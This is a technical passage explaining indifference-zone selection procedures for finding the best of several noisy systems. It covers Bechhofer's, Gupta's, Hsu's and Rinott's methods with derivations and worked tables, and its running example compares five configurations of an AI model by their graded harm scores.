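# Indifference-zone selection procedures: how they guarantee finding the best of several systems, and how to set the margin when looking for the most dangerous AI model

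## The selection problem and why a margin is needed

Indifference-zone selection procedures are statistical methods for finding the best of several options when measurements contain random noise. They go back to a 1954 paper by Robert Bechhofer and belong to the branch of statistics called ranking and selection. The user first sets an acceptable chance of a wrong pick and a margin, which is the smallest lead over the runner-up that the user cares to detect. The procedure then determines how many measurements to take of each option. It is proven to keep the chance of a wrong pick within the acceptable limit, provided that the best option leads all the others by at least the margin.

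Engineers use these procedures to compare simulated inventory policies or plant layouts. The same mathematics applies when a tester wants to know which of several versions of an AI model does the most harm. Statisticians call the options being compared "populations", machine-learning researchers call them "arms", and simulation researchers call them "systems".

### Five configurations of one AI model

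Suppose a tester has five configurations of one AI model, A to E, which differ in their prompts, tools or fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of examples). In each trial, the tester gives a configuration a task, and a grader scores the harm in the response from 0 to 100. Scores vary from trial to trial even for the same configuration. A configuration's true mean is the average score it would get over infinitely many trials. The true means of A to E are 40, 35, 30, 20 and 20, but the tester does not know these numbers and wants to find the configuration with the highest mean. "Best" therefore means "most harmful" here, but the mathematics is the same whatever the scores measure.

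The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from the true mean. Its square root, the standard deviation (σ), is 20 points on the harm scale for all five configurations. If a tester runs n independent trials of one configuration, the average score, or sample mean, typically misses the true mean by about σ/√n, the standard error. That is 5 points after 16 trials and 2 points after 100. The difference between two sample means includes the errors of both, so its standard error is larger, σ√(2/n), or about 7 points after 16 trials each. A's true mean is only 5 points higher than B's, so with 16 trials each, B has the higher sample mean in about 24% of experiments.

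The natural rule is to pick the system with the highest sample mean. The natural measure of its reliability is the probability of correct selection (PCS), the chance, over repeated runs of the whole procedure, of picking the system with the highest true mean. If PCS is 0.95 and a thousand testers each run the experiment from scratch, about 950 of them will pick the best system. PCS is a property of the procedure, not the probability that a particular tester's pick is right. *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* (Eckman and Henderson, 2018) counts picking any of the tied systems as correct if several share the highest true mean.

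The tester in the example accepts an error probability (α) of 0.05, so the target is a PCS of at least 1 − α = 0.95. A target is only useful if it exceeds 1/k, where k is the number of systems, because picking a system at random already achieves a PCS of 1/k, or 20% with five configurations.

### Why no fixed number of trials is enough

It would be convenient to have a number of trials that secures 95% whatever the true means are. No such number exists, and two systems are enough to see why. Let the scores follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same σ, and let d be the true gap between the two means. Then

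PCS = Φ( d√n / (σ√2) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. More trials push PCS up, and a smaller gap pulls it back down. With σ = 20 the formula gives these values:

| True gap (points) | 100 trials each | 10,000 trials each | 1,000,000 trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 63.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 63.8% | over 99.9% |
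| 0.01 | 50.1% | 51.4% | 63.8% |

Cutting the gap by a factor of ten costs a factor of a hundred in trials. Whatever n the tester fixes beforehand, there are gaps small enough to bring the pick back to a coin toss, and with five nearly tied systems it falls to one chance in five. Jacobovic and Zuk (2017), in *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations*, make the point with the extreme case. If all the means are equal, no amount of sampling can tell the systems apart, and PCS does not respond to n at all. (Under the convention that any tied winner is correct, an exact tie is harmless and the trouble lies in the near-ties around it.)

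A more sophisticated rule than "highest sample mean" does not help. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) gives a more general argument, shown here for two systems. Let p(d) be the chance that the tester picks A when A's true mean exceeds B's by d, with d negative when B is the more harmful. A 95% guarantee at every gap requires p(d) to be at least 0.95 for every positive d and at most 0.05 for every negative d. But for most statistical rules p(d) varies continuously with d, so it cannot jump from 0.05 to 0.95 at zero, and the guarantee must fail for some gaps close to zero.

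One way around this is to give up the fixed sample size. *Indifference-Zone-Free Selection of the Best* (Fan, Hong and Nelson, 2016) presents procedures in which the tester samples one round at a time and stops only when the accumulated difference between two systems is too large to attribute to chance. A real difference in means, however small, adds up in proportion to the number of rounds, while noise adds up more slowly, so a boundary that grows at a rate between the two will eventually separate them. These procedures reach the target PCS whenever all the means are distinct. If two means are exactly equal, though, sampling may never stop. At a tie, the tester then need not pick either system, so the chances of picking A and of picking B no longer have to sum to one, and the continuity argument does not apply.

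For most purposes, it is excessive to demand high confidence of finding the best system however small its lead. Eckman and Henderson call this demand unreasonable from the decision-maker's perspective. Few testers would pay for a million trials to learn which of two configurations scores 0.01 points higher on a 100-point harm scale.

### Bechhofer's compromise

Bechhofer's answer was to ask for the guarantee only where the leader is clearly ahead. Number the systems by their true means, so that μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μₖ (the tester does not know which system is which). The requirement, as Kim and Nelson (2003) present it in *Selecting the Best System*, becomes

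P(pick system 1) ≥ 1 − α whenever μ₁ − μ₂ ≥ δ,

where the margin δ > 0 is the smallest difference the experimenter thinks worth detecting. In the running example δ = 5. The smallest gap that the guarantee has to cover is now 5 points instead of zero, so a finite number of trials is enough, and when the variance is known a short formula gives it. The margin also removes the difficulty with continuity: p(d) has to reach 0.95 only at d = 5 and to drop to 0.05 only at d = −5, which leaves it ten points over which to climb.

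A configuration of means is the full list of the k true means. The preference zone is the set of configurations in which the best system leads the second best by at least δ, and the indifference zone is the set of all others. With two systems, both zones can be drawn on a square chart, with A's true mean on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100. Ties lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The indifference zone is a band around that diagonal, reaching 5 points above and below it. The preference zone is the two remaining triangles. A is more harmful by at least 5 points in the lower right triangle, and B is in the upper left. The 95% guarantee holds in the triangles, and PCS there is lowest along the edges that border the band.

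For more than two systems, those edges generalize to the slippage configuration, in which every system except the best is exactly δ below it. In the example, this is 40, 35, 35, 35, 35. Only the gaps matter, so 90, 85, 85, 85, 85 is just as hard. Kim and Nelson note that when the tester picks the system with the highest sample mean, no other configuration in the preference zone gives a lower PCS, so this is the least favorable configuration. Intuitively, each of the other systems is as close to the best as the margin allows, so each has a good chance of a lucky sample.

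With 100 trials per configuration, the true means of the example (40, 35, 30, 20, 20) give a PCS of about 96%, because only B is a serious rival to A. The slippage configuration gives about 88.5% with the same number of trials. For the true means, 100 trials would be enough, but the tester doesn't know those means. The guarantee has to hold across the whole preference zone, so the tester must plan for the slippage configuration and run more trials than the actual means require.

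The example lies on the border of the preference zone, since A leads B by exactly 5. If B's true mean were 36, the list would fall into the indifference zone and the 95% guarantee would no longer apply, but the tester would have no way of knowing this. The zone is called "indifference" because a user who sets δ = 5 does not mind which of two systems is picked if they differ by less than 5. Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, give the example of a warehouse operator with 25 simulated inventory policies who regards differences in expected profit below about $10,000 as practically equivalent, and so sets δ at $10,000. Whether a procedure then reliably picks a system close to the best is a separate question, measured by the probability of good selection (PGS). δ also has roles other than marking which differences the user does not care about.

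Papers differ in what they call the indifference zone. Hong and colleagues use "indifference zone" (IZ) for the set of means in which the best system is more than δ ahead. Eckman and Henderson call almost the same set the preference zone.

### From fertilizer trials to simulation

In the early 1950s, the standard way to compare several treatments was to test the hypothesis that all their means are equal, usually by analysis of variance. Milton and Rizvi (1989), in *On Computation of Integrals for Selection from Multivariate Normal Populations*, write that such a test is often inadequate for typical cases like comparing several drugs for one disease or several fertilizers for one crop, because the experimenter's real goal is to find the best one. Rejecting equality establishes that some difference exists but does not identify the best treatment. The AI example has the same problem. With 30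 trials per configuration, the test would reject equality in well over nine experiments out of ten, mostly because D and E score low, but B would still score higher than A in about one experiment in six.

Paulson (1949) raised this complaint before Bechhofer did, in *A Multiple Decision Procedure for Certain Problems in the Analysis of Variance*. According to Fu and Henderson (2017), in *History of Seeking Better Solutions, aka Simulation Optimization*, Bechhofer's paper begins with the same motive and cites Paulson. Paulson also suggested several kinds of guarantee, but gave no practical sampling rules for achieving them. Fu and Henderson think this may be why Bechhofer and Shanti Gupta, who supplied the first provable guarantees, usually get the credit for founding the field. Gupta's 1956 procedure relaxes a different part of the problem. It works with any sample size and any configuration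 of means, but it returns a subset of systems that contains the best with the required probability, and the subset may well have several members.

Computer simulation looked like an obvious next application for these methods. As early as 1959, simulation researchers were pointing out that analysis of variance suited their work badly, since anyone comparing two different simulated designs already knows that their means differ. Richard Conway recommended ranking and selection instead in 1963, and Kleijnen, Naylor and Seaks (1972) wrote a tutorial for people who simulate businesses, *The Use of Multiple Ranking Procedures to Analyze Simulations of Management Systems*. But the methods were not widely used until much later. Fu and Henderson attribute the delay partly to the fact that the early procedures could typically handle only about ten systems within a reasonable sampling budget, fewer than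 simulation users had.

The procedures also changed when selection moved from field and clinical trials to computer simulation. One round of observations in a trial can take weeks or months, as Fan and colleagues point out, so experimenters collected data in large batches and decided at the end. A simulation run takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes, and the results arrive one after another. This made it attractive, from the 1990s on, to check the data after every round and drop weak systems early, an idea Paulson had worked out in 1964. Trials of an AI model are like simulation runs in that the tester can nearly always run one more.

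Commercial simulation packages now include some of these procedures, and researchers have adapted them to parallel computers for problems with thousands of systems. *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026) uses a two-stage procedure, published by Yosef Rinott in 1978, to compare candidate schedules. It contrasts this procedure with methods that fix the computing budget and make PCS as high as that budget allows. In an indifference-zone procedure, the user instead fixes the PCS, and the number of simulations has no upper limit known in advance.

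## Bechhofer's single-stage procedure

Bechhofer's procedure assumes that the scores are independent and follow normal distributions, and that all k systems have the same variance σ², which the tester knows beforehand. The tester runs

n = 2h²σ²/δ² (rounded up)

trials of each system and picks the one with the highest sample mean. The constant h depends only on the number of systems and the error probability α. For five systems and α = 0.05 it is about 2.160. In the running example, with σ = 20 and δ = 5, the formula gives 149.3, so the tester runs 150 trials of each configuration and 750 in all. "Single-stage" means that the tester fixes n before seeing any data and makes one decision at the end.

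Kim and Nelson call this essentially a power calculation, meaning a calculation of how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size. The sample size depends on σ and δ only through their ratio, so the units of measurement don't matter. Goldsman's *Comparing Systems* (2020) gives two examples with four systems. Detecting a lead of 0.2 standard deviations with 99% probability takes 361 observations per system, while detecting a lead of 0.6 standard deviations with 95% probability takes 24.

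### Deriving the guarantee

As before, system 1 has the highest true mean. Call the other k − 1 systems its rivals, and let X̄ᵢ be the sample mean of system i after n trials. For each rival, take the observed difference from system 1, subtract the true difference and divide by the standard error:

Zᵢ = [ (X̄ᵢ − X̄₁) − (μᵢ − μ₁) ] / ( σ√(2/n) ).

Zᵢ is the amount by which chance has favored rival i over the best system, in standard errors. It follows the standard normal distribution whatever the true means are. Now suppose that the best system leads every rival by at least δ. The guarantee follows in five steps:

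1. P(pick system 1) = P(X̄ᵢ < X̄₁ for every rival i), because the tester picks the highest sample mean.
2. This equals P(Zᵢ < (μ₁ − μᵢ) / (σ√(2/n)) for every rival i), which is the same event written in terms of the Zs.
3. This is at least P(Zᵢ < δ / (σ√(2/n)) for every rival i), because every true gap μ₁ − μᵢ is at least δ.
4. This is at least P(Zᵢ < h for every rival i), because n ≥ 2h²σ²/δ² makes δ / (σ√(2/n)) at least h.
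5. This equals 1 − α, by the choice of h.

Step 3 removes the unknown means from the problem, and step 4 removes the variance. The value h is then the 1 − α quantile of the maximum of k − 1 standard normal variables, so the largest of them stays below h with probability 1 − α.

The Zs are correlated because each contains the sampling error of the same X̄₁. If system 1 has an unlucky run of trials, all its rivals look better at once. The covariance of X̄ᵢ − X̄₁ and X̄ⱼ − X̄₁ is the variance of the shared term, σ²/n. Each difference has variance 2σ²/n, so the correlation is 1/2. A tester who ignored this correlation could split the 5% error equally among the four rivals, allowing 1.25% for each (the Bonferroni method). That is also valid, but it gives a constant of 2.241 and requires 161 trials per configuration instead of 150.

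With two systems there is only one Z, and h is the familiar 1.645. With more, h comes from a table or a numerical calculation. Goldsman derives the equation by holding the best system's sampling error at a value x. The rivals are then independent of one another, so the probability that all of them stay below the best is a simple power. Averaging over x gives

∫ Φᵏ⁻¹(x + √2·h) φ(x) dx = 1 − α,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all x. Published tables need some care here, because some of them, like Goldsman's equation, treat the whole of √2·h as the constant. The sample size is then the square of that constant times σ²/δ², without the factor of 2.

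Hong and colleagues derive the same procedure from k hypothesis tests, one per system. They declare a system the best if its sample mean exceeds the highest of the others by at least some cutoff z. If z is positive, some experiments would end without a selection. Setting z to zero ensures that exactly one system passes, and the tester can then choose n to keep the chance of missing the true best below α.

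### Why the slippage configuration is the hardest case

PCS is lowest in the slippage configuration, and step 2 of the derivation shows why. The true means appear there only in the upper limits on the Zs, and each limit rises with the corresponding rival's gap. Widening one gap while the others stay fixed therefore never lowers PCS. Every gap in the preference zone is at least δ, so PCS reaches its minimum when every gap equals δ, which makes step 3 an equality. With 150 trials per configuration, PCS is just over 95% when the true means are 40, 35, 35, 35, 35, and about 98.5% at the example's true means of 40, 35, 30, 20, 20.

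According to *Ranking and Selection with Covariates for Personalized Decision Making* (2017), the slippage configuration is least favorable for many selection procedures. Its proof of a similar result for a more general problem requires that the number of observations not depend on the means. Bechhofer's procedure meets that condition because n is the same whatever the means are. The argument above does not apply directly to a procedure that stops early because one system looks weak.

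The guarantee can be proved without identifying the least favorable configuration. Kim and Nelson say they are concerned only with making sure that the guarantee holds, and the five steps do that by bounding PCS from below. This is useful for more complicated procedures, whose hardest case may be difficult to find.

### How the sample size grows

The table starts from the running example (k = 5, δ = 5, α = 0.05, σ = 20) and changes one input at a time.

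| Case | h | Trials per system | Trials in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2.160 | 150 | 750 |
| δ = 10 | 2.160 | 38 | 190 |
| δ = 2.5 | 2.160 | 598 | 2,990 |
| k = 2 | 1.645 | 87 | 174 |
| k = 10 | 2.417 | 187 | 1,870 |
| k = 100 | 3.045 | 297 | 29,700 |
| α = 0.10 | 1.838 | 109 | 545 |
| α = 0.01 | 2.772 | 246 | 1,230 |

Of all the inputs, the margin δ has by far the largest effect on the number of trials. Halving δ quadruples the number of trials, apart from rounding. Cutting the error probability from 5% to 1% requires only 64% more trials, because the tails of the normal distribution fall off quickly and a small increase in h removes most of the remaining error.

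Going from 5 systems to 100 roughly doubles the trials needed per system. Each added system could outscore the best one by chance, but the maximum of many normal variables grows slowly with their number. The total number of trials still rises about fortyfold, because there are 20 times as many systems to test.

For very large k, n is approximately (2σ²/δ²) ln(k − 1), a simple formula that Jacobovic and Zuk attribute to Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund. It describes the trend well but is unreliable for planning. For 100 systems in the running example, it gives 147 trials each, about half of the 297 that the tester needs. The formula omits the target PCS, whose effect on n fades only slowly as k increases.

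### Gupta's subset rule

Suppose the tester can afford only 50 trials of each configuration. Bechhofer's procedure has nothing to offer at δ = 5, but Gupta's subset rule works with any n. The tester keeps every system whose sample mean is no more than

w = hσ√(2/n)

below the highest sample mean, and drops the rest. The constant h is the same as in Bechhofer's procedure. With 50 trials each, w is 8.6 points. At the example's true means, this rule nearly always keeps A, usually keeps B, and keeps C in roughly a third of experiments.

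The proof is a shorter version of the one above. The rule drops the best system only if some rival's sample mean exceeds its own by more than w. Since no rival has a higher true mean, this requires sampling error to favor that rival by more than h standard errors. With probability 1 − α, this happens for none of the rivals. The proof does not use δ, so the best system survives with probability at least 95% whatever the true means are.

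However, the tester may learn very little from this rule. If all five true means are equal, each configuration survives with probability 95%, and the rule keeps 4.75 of the five on average. Eckman and Henderson point out that when several systems tie for the best, the guarantee covers each of them separately, which is stronger than guaranteeing that at least one survives. They see such rules as mainly useful for screening many systems, where a small first round can remove the clearly inferior ones.

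Gupta's allowance w gives another way to read Bechhofer's sample size, because requiring n ≥ 2h²σ²/δ² is the same as requiring w ≤ δ. Bechhofer's tester takes enough samples to bring the allowance down to the margin, then names a single winner.

### Intervals for the difference from the best of the rest

Neither rule reports how far apart the systems are. A tester who has picked A may still want to know whether B is nearly as harmful, and a plant manager may prefer the second-best design if it is easier to install. Multiple comparisons with the best (MCB) answers such questions with a confidence interval for each system. The quantity of interest for system i is

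μᵢ − (the highest true mean among the other systems).

For the best system, this is its lead over the runner-up. For every other system, it is negative, or zero if the system ties for best, and its size is how far the system falls below the best.

Hsu (1984), in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, constructed two-sided intervals for these quantities. Let Dᵢ be the sample mean of system i minus the highest sample mean among the others. When the variance is known, the interval runs from Dᵢ − w to Dᵢ + w, except that a lower end above zero or an upper end below zero is replaced by zero. The probability that all k intervals contain their true values is at least 1 − α.

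Suppose the tester runs the 150 trials of each configuration, so that w is 4.99, and gets the following sample means:

| Configuration | Sample mean | Difference from the best of the rest | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.6 | 4.5 | −0.5 to 9.5 |
| B | 36.1 | −4.5 | −9.5 to 0.5 |
| C | 29.2 | −11.4 | −16.4 to 0 |
| D | 20.9 | −19.7 | −24.7 to 0 |
| E | 18.8 | −21.8 | −26.8 to 0 |

C, D and E have an upper limit of zero, so the tester can rule them out as the most harmful. A and B remain, the same two that Gupta's rule would keep. A may be the most harmful by as much as 9.5 points, or it may be up to 0.5 points below B.

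All five intervals hold if random error has raised no rival relative to the best system by more than w, which has probability 1 − α whatever the true means are. In that case, the best system's true lead over each rival is at most its observed lead plus w. This proves the upper limit for the best system and the lower limits for all the others. The remaining limits hold automatically, because the best system's difference cannot be negative and no other system's can be positive, so the adjustment at zero does not lower the joint confidence level.

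These intervals are also narrower than those for all ten pairwise differences, which would need an allowance of about 6.3 points at the same n and confidence level. They are narrower because MCB doesn't compare the losers with each other. Finner, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning for Confidence Sets, Confident Directions, and Decision Paths*, suggest using MCB to find out which genetic subgroups of patients benefit most from a drug and which do practically as well. Differences between subgroups that respond poorly are of little interest in that setting.

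### Why the pick is always within δ of the best

Bechhofer's original requirement does not apply in the indifference zone, so if B's true mean were 38 instead of 35, the requirement would not rule out picking even D. The MCB intervals cover this case. The picked system has the highest sample mean, so its sample mean minus the highest of the others is at least zero, and the lower end of its interval is at least −w. Bechhofer's sample size makes w at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − α, the picked system's true mean is no more than δ below the highest true mean among the others.

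This holds whatever the true means are. With B at 38, the tester may well pick B, but the chance of picking a configuration more than 5 points less harmful than A is at most 5%. In the preference zone, this is the same as the original guarantee, since only the best system lies within δ of the top. (The event behind the intervals excludes a system exactly δ below with probability one.) Bechhofer's procedure therefore guarantees a PGS of at least 1 − α as well as its PCS, from the same observations. Not every procedure with a PCS guarantee also guarantees PGS.

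The observed lead can tighten the bound on the pick's shortfall. Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, proved that the shortfall is at most δ minus the pick's observed lead over the runner-up, or zero if the lead exceeds δ. In the table above, A leads by 4.5 points, so the bound is 0.5 points instead of 5. At the example's true means, the observed lead exceeds 5 points in about half of all experiments, and the tester can then state with 95% confidence that the pick is the best system.

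*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for all Distances from the "Best"* (Hsu, 1981) extended this kind of bound from the picked system to all k systems. Hsu's 1984 paper connected the two original approaches by showing that the lower limits of the intervals imply Bechhofer's guarantee and the upper limits imply Gupta's. Finner and colleagues stress that the intervals hold simultaneously, so the tester can report the pick, the surviving subset and the distances at a single 95% confidence level, with no further correction.

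### Known variance and a fixed sample size

The formula for n requires σ, which testers rarely know. A tester who guesses too high runs more trials than necessary but keeps the guarantee. Scores between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50, so a tester who knows nothing else could plan for 50 and run 934 trials per configuration, more than six times as many as with σ = 20. If the tester instead plans for 20 and the true value is 30, the guarantee fails, and PCS in the slippage configuration drops from 95% to about 80%.

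Kim and Nelson note that no single-stage procedure can guarantee PCS when the variances are unknown, so estimating σ from the same n trials is not enough. The tester needs a first round of trials to estimate the variances and a second round whose size depends on those estimates, as in Rinott's two-stage procedure.

The variances may also differ between systems. Even in Kim and Nelson's simple inventory model, the largest variance is almost four times the smallest. Bechhofer's procedure gives every system the same number of trials, which is too few for a noisy system and more than necessary for a steady one. Goldsman calls unequal variances "sometimes a big problem" for the procedure and considers non-normality less serious.

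Even when the variance is known and equal, the procedure often uses more trials than it needs. At the example's true means, about 88 trials per configuration would bring PCS to 95%, but the tester has to run 150. If B, C, D and E all had a true mean of 20, 10 trials each would be enough, for a total of 50 instead of 750. A's lead would be obvious from the sample means after the first few dozen trials, but the single-stage design doesn't provide for checking them partway through, as sequential procedures such as Kim and Nelson's do.

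## Rinott's two-stage procedure for unknown variances

Rinott's procedure estimates each system's variance in a first round of trials and uses those estimates to set the size of the second round. Chen and Zhang report that Bechhofer, Charles Dunnett and Milton Sobel raised the possibility of two-stage selection in 1954, the same year as Bechhofer's own procedure, and that Edward Dudewicz showed in 1971 that a single stage is not enough when the variances are unknown and unequal.

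### Why a single stage fails

Any fixed number of trials is too small once σ is large enough. With 150 trials of each configuration, PCS in the slippage configuration is about 66% at σ = 40, and it falls toward 20%, the rate for a random pick, as σ grows.

A better selection rule does not help. Suppose there are five versions of the experiment, and in each a different configuration leads the other four by exactly 5 points. If σ is enormous, the noise hides the lead, and the data look practically the same in all five versions. Any rule then has practically the same chance of picking A in every version, and likewise for B, C, D and E. These five chances add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is 20% or less. In the version where that configuration is the best, PCS is at most about 20%. The tester could see from the data that σ is large, but only after all the trials have been run.

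This argument applies only when the variances have no known upper limit, as is often the case for profits or waiting times. Harm scores between 0 and 100 have a limited variance, so a tester can still plan for the largest possible σ.

Running 20 trials of each configuration to estimate σ and putting the estimate into Bechhofer's formula gives a PCS of about 93% in the slippage configuration, slightly below the target. Underestimating σ leads to too few trials, which lowers PCS more than the extra trials from overestimating σ raise it. Kim and Nelson note that a valid procedure has to allow for the uncertainty in the variance estimates, which always requires more sampling than when the variances are known.

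### Stein's device

Charles Stein had solved the problem for a single mean in 1945. Suppose the tester wants to estimate the true mean μ of one configuration to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and without knowing σ. The tester runs n0 trials and calculates the sample variance

S² = (sum of squared deviations from the first-stage mean) / (n0 − 1).

The tester then chooses a total sample size N that depends on the data only through S², runs the remaining N − n0 trials, and averages all N scores. Stein's result is that

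(X̄ − μ) / (S/√N)

follows Student's t distribution with n0 − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever σ is. This distribution resembles the normal but has heavier tails, which shrink as n0 increases.

This holds because, for normal data, the sample variance is independent of the sample mean. The tester can learn from S² how noisy the first 20 scores were, but not whether their average was too high or too low. Given S², and therefore N, the overall average is still normal with mean μ and variance σ²/N. So √N(X̄ − μ)/σ is a standard normal variable independent of S, and dividing it by S/σ gives a t variable by definition.

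With n0 = 20, a t variable lies within 2.093 of zero with probability 95%. The tester therefore needs at least (2.093 × S/5)² trials, which is 71 if S is 20. If σ were known to be 20, 62 trials would be enough, so not knowing σ adds nine trials.

Testers can easily break two conditions in practice. S must come from the first stage alone, without being updated with second-stage scores, and N must not depend on the first-stage mean.

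### The procedure

With several systems, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose δ, α and a first-stage sample size n0, and find the constant h for these values of α and n0 and for the number of systems k.
2. Run n0 trials of every system, independently of one another, and calculate each system's sample variance Sᵢ².
3. Set each system's total sample size to Nᵢ = max( n0, (hSᵢ/δ)² rounded up ).
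4. Run Nᵢ − n0 more trials of system i.
5. Average all Nᵢ scores of each system and pick the system with the highest average.

Hong and colleagues describe this as Bechhofer's procedure with three changes: a first stage to estimate the variances, sample sizes proportional to those variances, and a new constant. (Bechhofer's formula has a factor of 2 that Rinott's h absorbs, so the figure to compare with h is √2 times Bechhofer's constant, or 3.055 for five systems and α = 0.05.)

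In the running example with n0 = 20, h is about 3.385. If every sample standard deviation is 20, each configuration needs (3.385 × 20/5)² = 183.3 trials, so the tester runs 184 of each, or 920 in total. Bechhofer's procedure with known σ needs 750 trials in total.

Now suppose one configuration has S = 40, perhaps because it alternates between refusing a task and carrying it out in full. That configuration needs 734 trials and the other four still need 184 each, for a total of 1,470. A tester using Bechhofer's procedure would have to plan for σ = 40 for all five configurations and run 598 trials of each, for a total of 2,990.

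The tester cannot know these totals beforehand. Even if every true σ is exactly 20, its estimate from 20 trials varies, so Nᵢ has an 80% chance of falling between about 110 and 260.

Nelson (2022), in *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, applies the procedure to four simulated system designs, scored by time until failure. With n0 = 50, δ = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the designs needed 809, 625, 769 and 1,244 runs, with the most for the design that had the highest variance. Design 2 had the highest average, 9,755, followed by design 1 at 9,411, a gap well below δ. Nelson concludes with 95% confidence that design 2 is within 1,000 time units of the best, and that it is the best if the top two designs' true averages differ by at least 1,000.

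This conclusion relies on both the PCS guarantee and a PGS guarantee, and Nelson credits the proof of the PGS guarantee to Frank Matejcik and Nelson (1995). The tester can also report confidence intervals for each system's difference from the best of the rest. Goldsman and Nelson (1998), in *Statistical Screening, Selection, and Multiple Comparison Procedures in Computer Simulation*, give these intervals the same form as in the known-variance case, with δ as the allowance on either side. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, mention two other two-stage procedures, published by Chick and Wu in 2005, that instead keep the expected opportunity cost below a limit the user sets.

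### Why the guarantee holds

Rinott's paper, *On two-stage selection procedures and related probability-inequalities* (1978), derives lower bounds on PCS and uses them to set the second-stage sample size. As before, system 1 is the best and leads every rival by at least δ. For each rival i, let

Zᵢ = [ (X̄ᵢ − X̄₁) − (μᵢ − μ₁) ] / √( σᵢ²/Nᵢ + σ₁²/N₁ ),

where σᵢ² is the true variance of system i and X̄ᵢ its overall average. The proof first treats the sample variances as given and averages over them at the end.

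Conditional on the sample variances Sᵢ², the sample sizes are fixed numbers. By Stein's argument, the overall averages are still normal and centered on the true means, so each Zᵢ is standard normal. The tester picks system 1 if every Zᵢ is below (μ₁ − μᵢ) divided by the square root above, and this limit is at least δ divided by the same square root.

**Replace the sample sizes.** Since Nᵢ is at least (hSᵢ/δ)², the variance σᵢ²/Nᵢ is at most (δ/h)² × σᵢ²/Sᵢ². Putting this in for both systems shows that the limit on Zᵢ is at least

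Qᵢ = h / √( σᵢ²/Sᵢ² + σ₁²/S₁² ).

The margin δ has now dropped out, and the variances appear only as ratios of true to estimated values.

**Slepian's inequality gives a lower bound on PCS.** As in Bechhofer's procedure, the Zs are positively correlated through the sampling error of system 1. But the correlations are no longer all 1/2 because they depend on the true variances and the sample sizes, so no single table could cover them. David Slepian proved in 1962 that if normal variables have no negative correlations, the probability that all of them stay below given limits is at least the product of the separate probabilities. Intuitively, positive correlation means that system 1's wins over its rivals tend to occur together. Given the sample variances, PCS is therefore at least Φ(Q₂) × Φ(Q₃) × … × Φ(Qₖ).

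**Average over the sample variances.** For normal data, (n0 − 1)Sᵢ²/σᵢ² follows the chi-square distribution with n0 − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever σᵢ is. Write ν = n0 − 1 and let f be the density of that distribution. If y stands for the chi-square variable of system 1 and x for that of a rival, then Q = h/√(ν(1/x + 1/y)). Once y is given, the factors for different rivals are independent and have the same average, so the average of their product is a simple power. Averaging over y as well gives the lower bound on PCS, and h is the value that makes this bound equal to the target:

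∫ [ ∫ Φ( h / √(ν(1/x + 1/y)) ) f(x) dx ]ᵏ⁻¹ f(y) dy = 1 − α.

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. The equation contains no unknown means or variances, so the same table of h values can be used in every application.

Chen and Kelton, in *Inferences from Indifference-Zone Selection Procedures*, write the proof as a chain of inequalities and measure the slack in them. They simulated ten systems in which the best led the other nine by exactly δ and every standard deviation was 6δ. With a 95% target and n0 = 20, Rinott's procedure picked the best system in 96.5% of experiments and used 5,412 observations on average. Bechhofer's procedure would need 4,210 if the variance were known.

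### Finding h

For decades, users took h from printed tables such as the one Rand Wilcox published in 1984. Software now solves the equation directly. *Rinott* (Rossetti, 2022) provides a function that takes the number of systems, the target PCS and the degrees of freedom, which equal n0 − 1. Entering n0 by mistake makes h too small. In *solving a complex double integral equation for a third variable*, a question on a programming forum, a user with two systems, n0 = 3 and a 99% target got h = 5.15 instead of the printed table's 10.276, because the code used 3 degrees of freedom instead of 2. Since the sample size grows with the square of h, the error would have cut the experiment to a quarter of the required size.

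Nelson avoids the integral by treating h as a quantile and estimating it by simulation. Each draw consists of a chi-square value y for the best system, and a chi-square value xᵢ and an independent standard normal value zᵢ for each rival. The simulation records the largest of the products zᵢ√(ν(1/xᵢ + 1/y)). The 95th percentile of these maxima over many draws estimates h for α = 0.05. Nelson uses 10,000 draws and takes the upper end of a confidence interval for the percentile, so that simulation error is unlikely to make h too small.

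### Dudewicz and Dalal's weighted means

Dudewicz and Siddhartha Dalal published a two-stage procedure in 1975, three years before Rinott. It uses a second version of Stein's result, in which the tester fixes the standard error beforehand.

In Rinott's procedure, the estimated standard error Sᵢ/√Nᵢ comes out at δ/h or slightly less, because Nᵢ has to be a whole number. Dudewicz and Dalal remove this small discrepancy by replacing the plain average with a weighted one. All first-stage scores share one weight, and the weights of the later scores are chosen so that the estimated standard error is exactly δ/h. Each system's weighted mean, minus its true mean and divided by δ/h, then follows a t distribution exactly. These t variables are independent across systems, so the equation for h has the same form as Bechhofer's:

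∫ Ψᵏ⁻¹(t + h) ψ(t) dt = 1 − α,

where Ψ and ψ are the distribution function and density of Student's t with n0 − 1 degrees of freedom. PCS in the slippage configuration is exactly 1 − α, and the proof does not need Slepian's inequality.

For the running example with n0 = 20, this equation gives h of about 3.258, or 170 trials per configuration at S = 20. Estimating the variances raises the number of trials per configuration from 150 to 170, and using a proof that works for plain averages raises it to Rinott's 184.

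The weights are hard to justify to non-statisticians. In the example, the first 20 scores get about 13% of the total weight although they make up 12% of the trials. Two configurations with identical sets of scores could therefore have different weighted means because their scores arrived in a different order. Rinott's procedure needs about 8% more trials here but ranks the systems by their ordinary averages.

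### Choosing the first-stage sample size

The user is free to choose n0. A small first stage gives unreliable variance estimates, and h has to be larger to compensate. For the running example (five systems, α = 0.05, S = 20), the effect is as follows:

| n0 | h | Trials per configuration |
|---|---|---|
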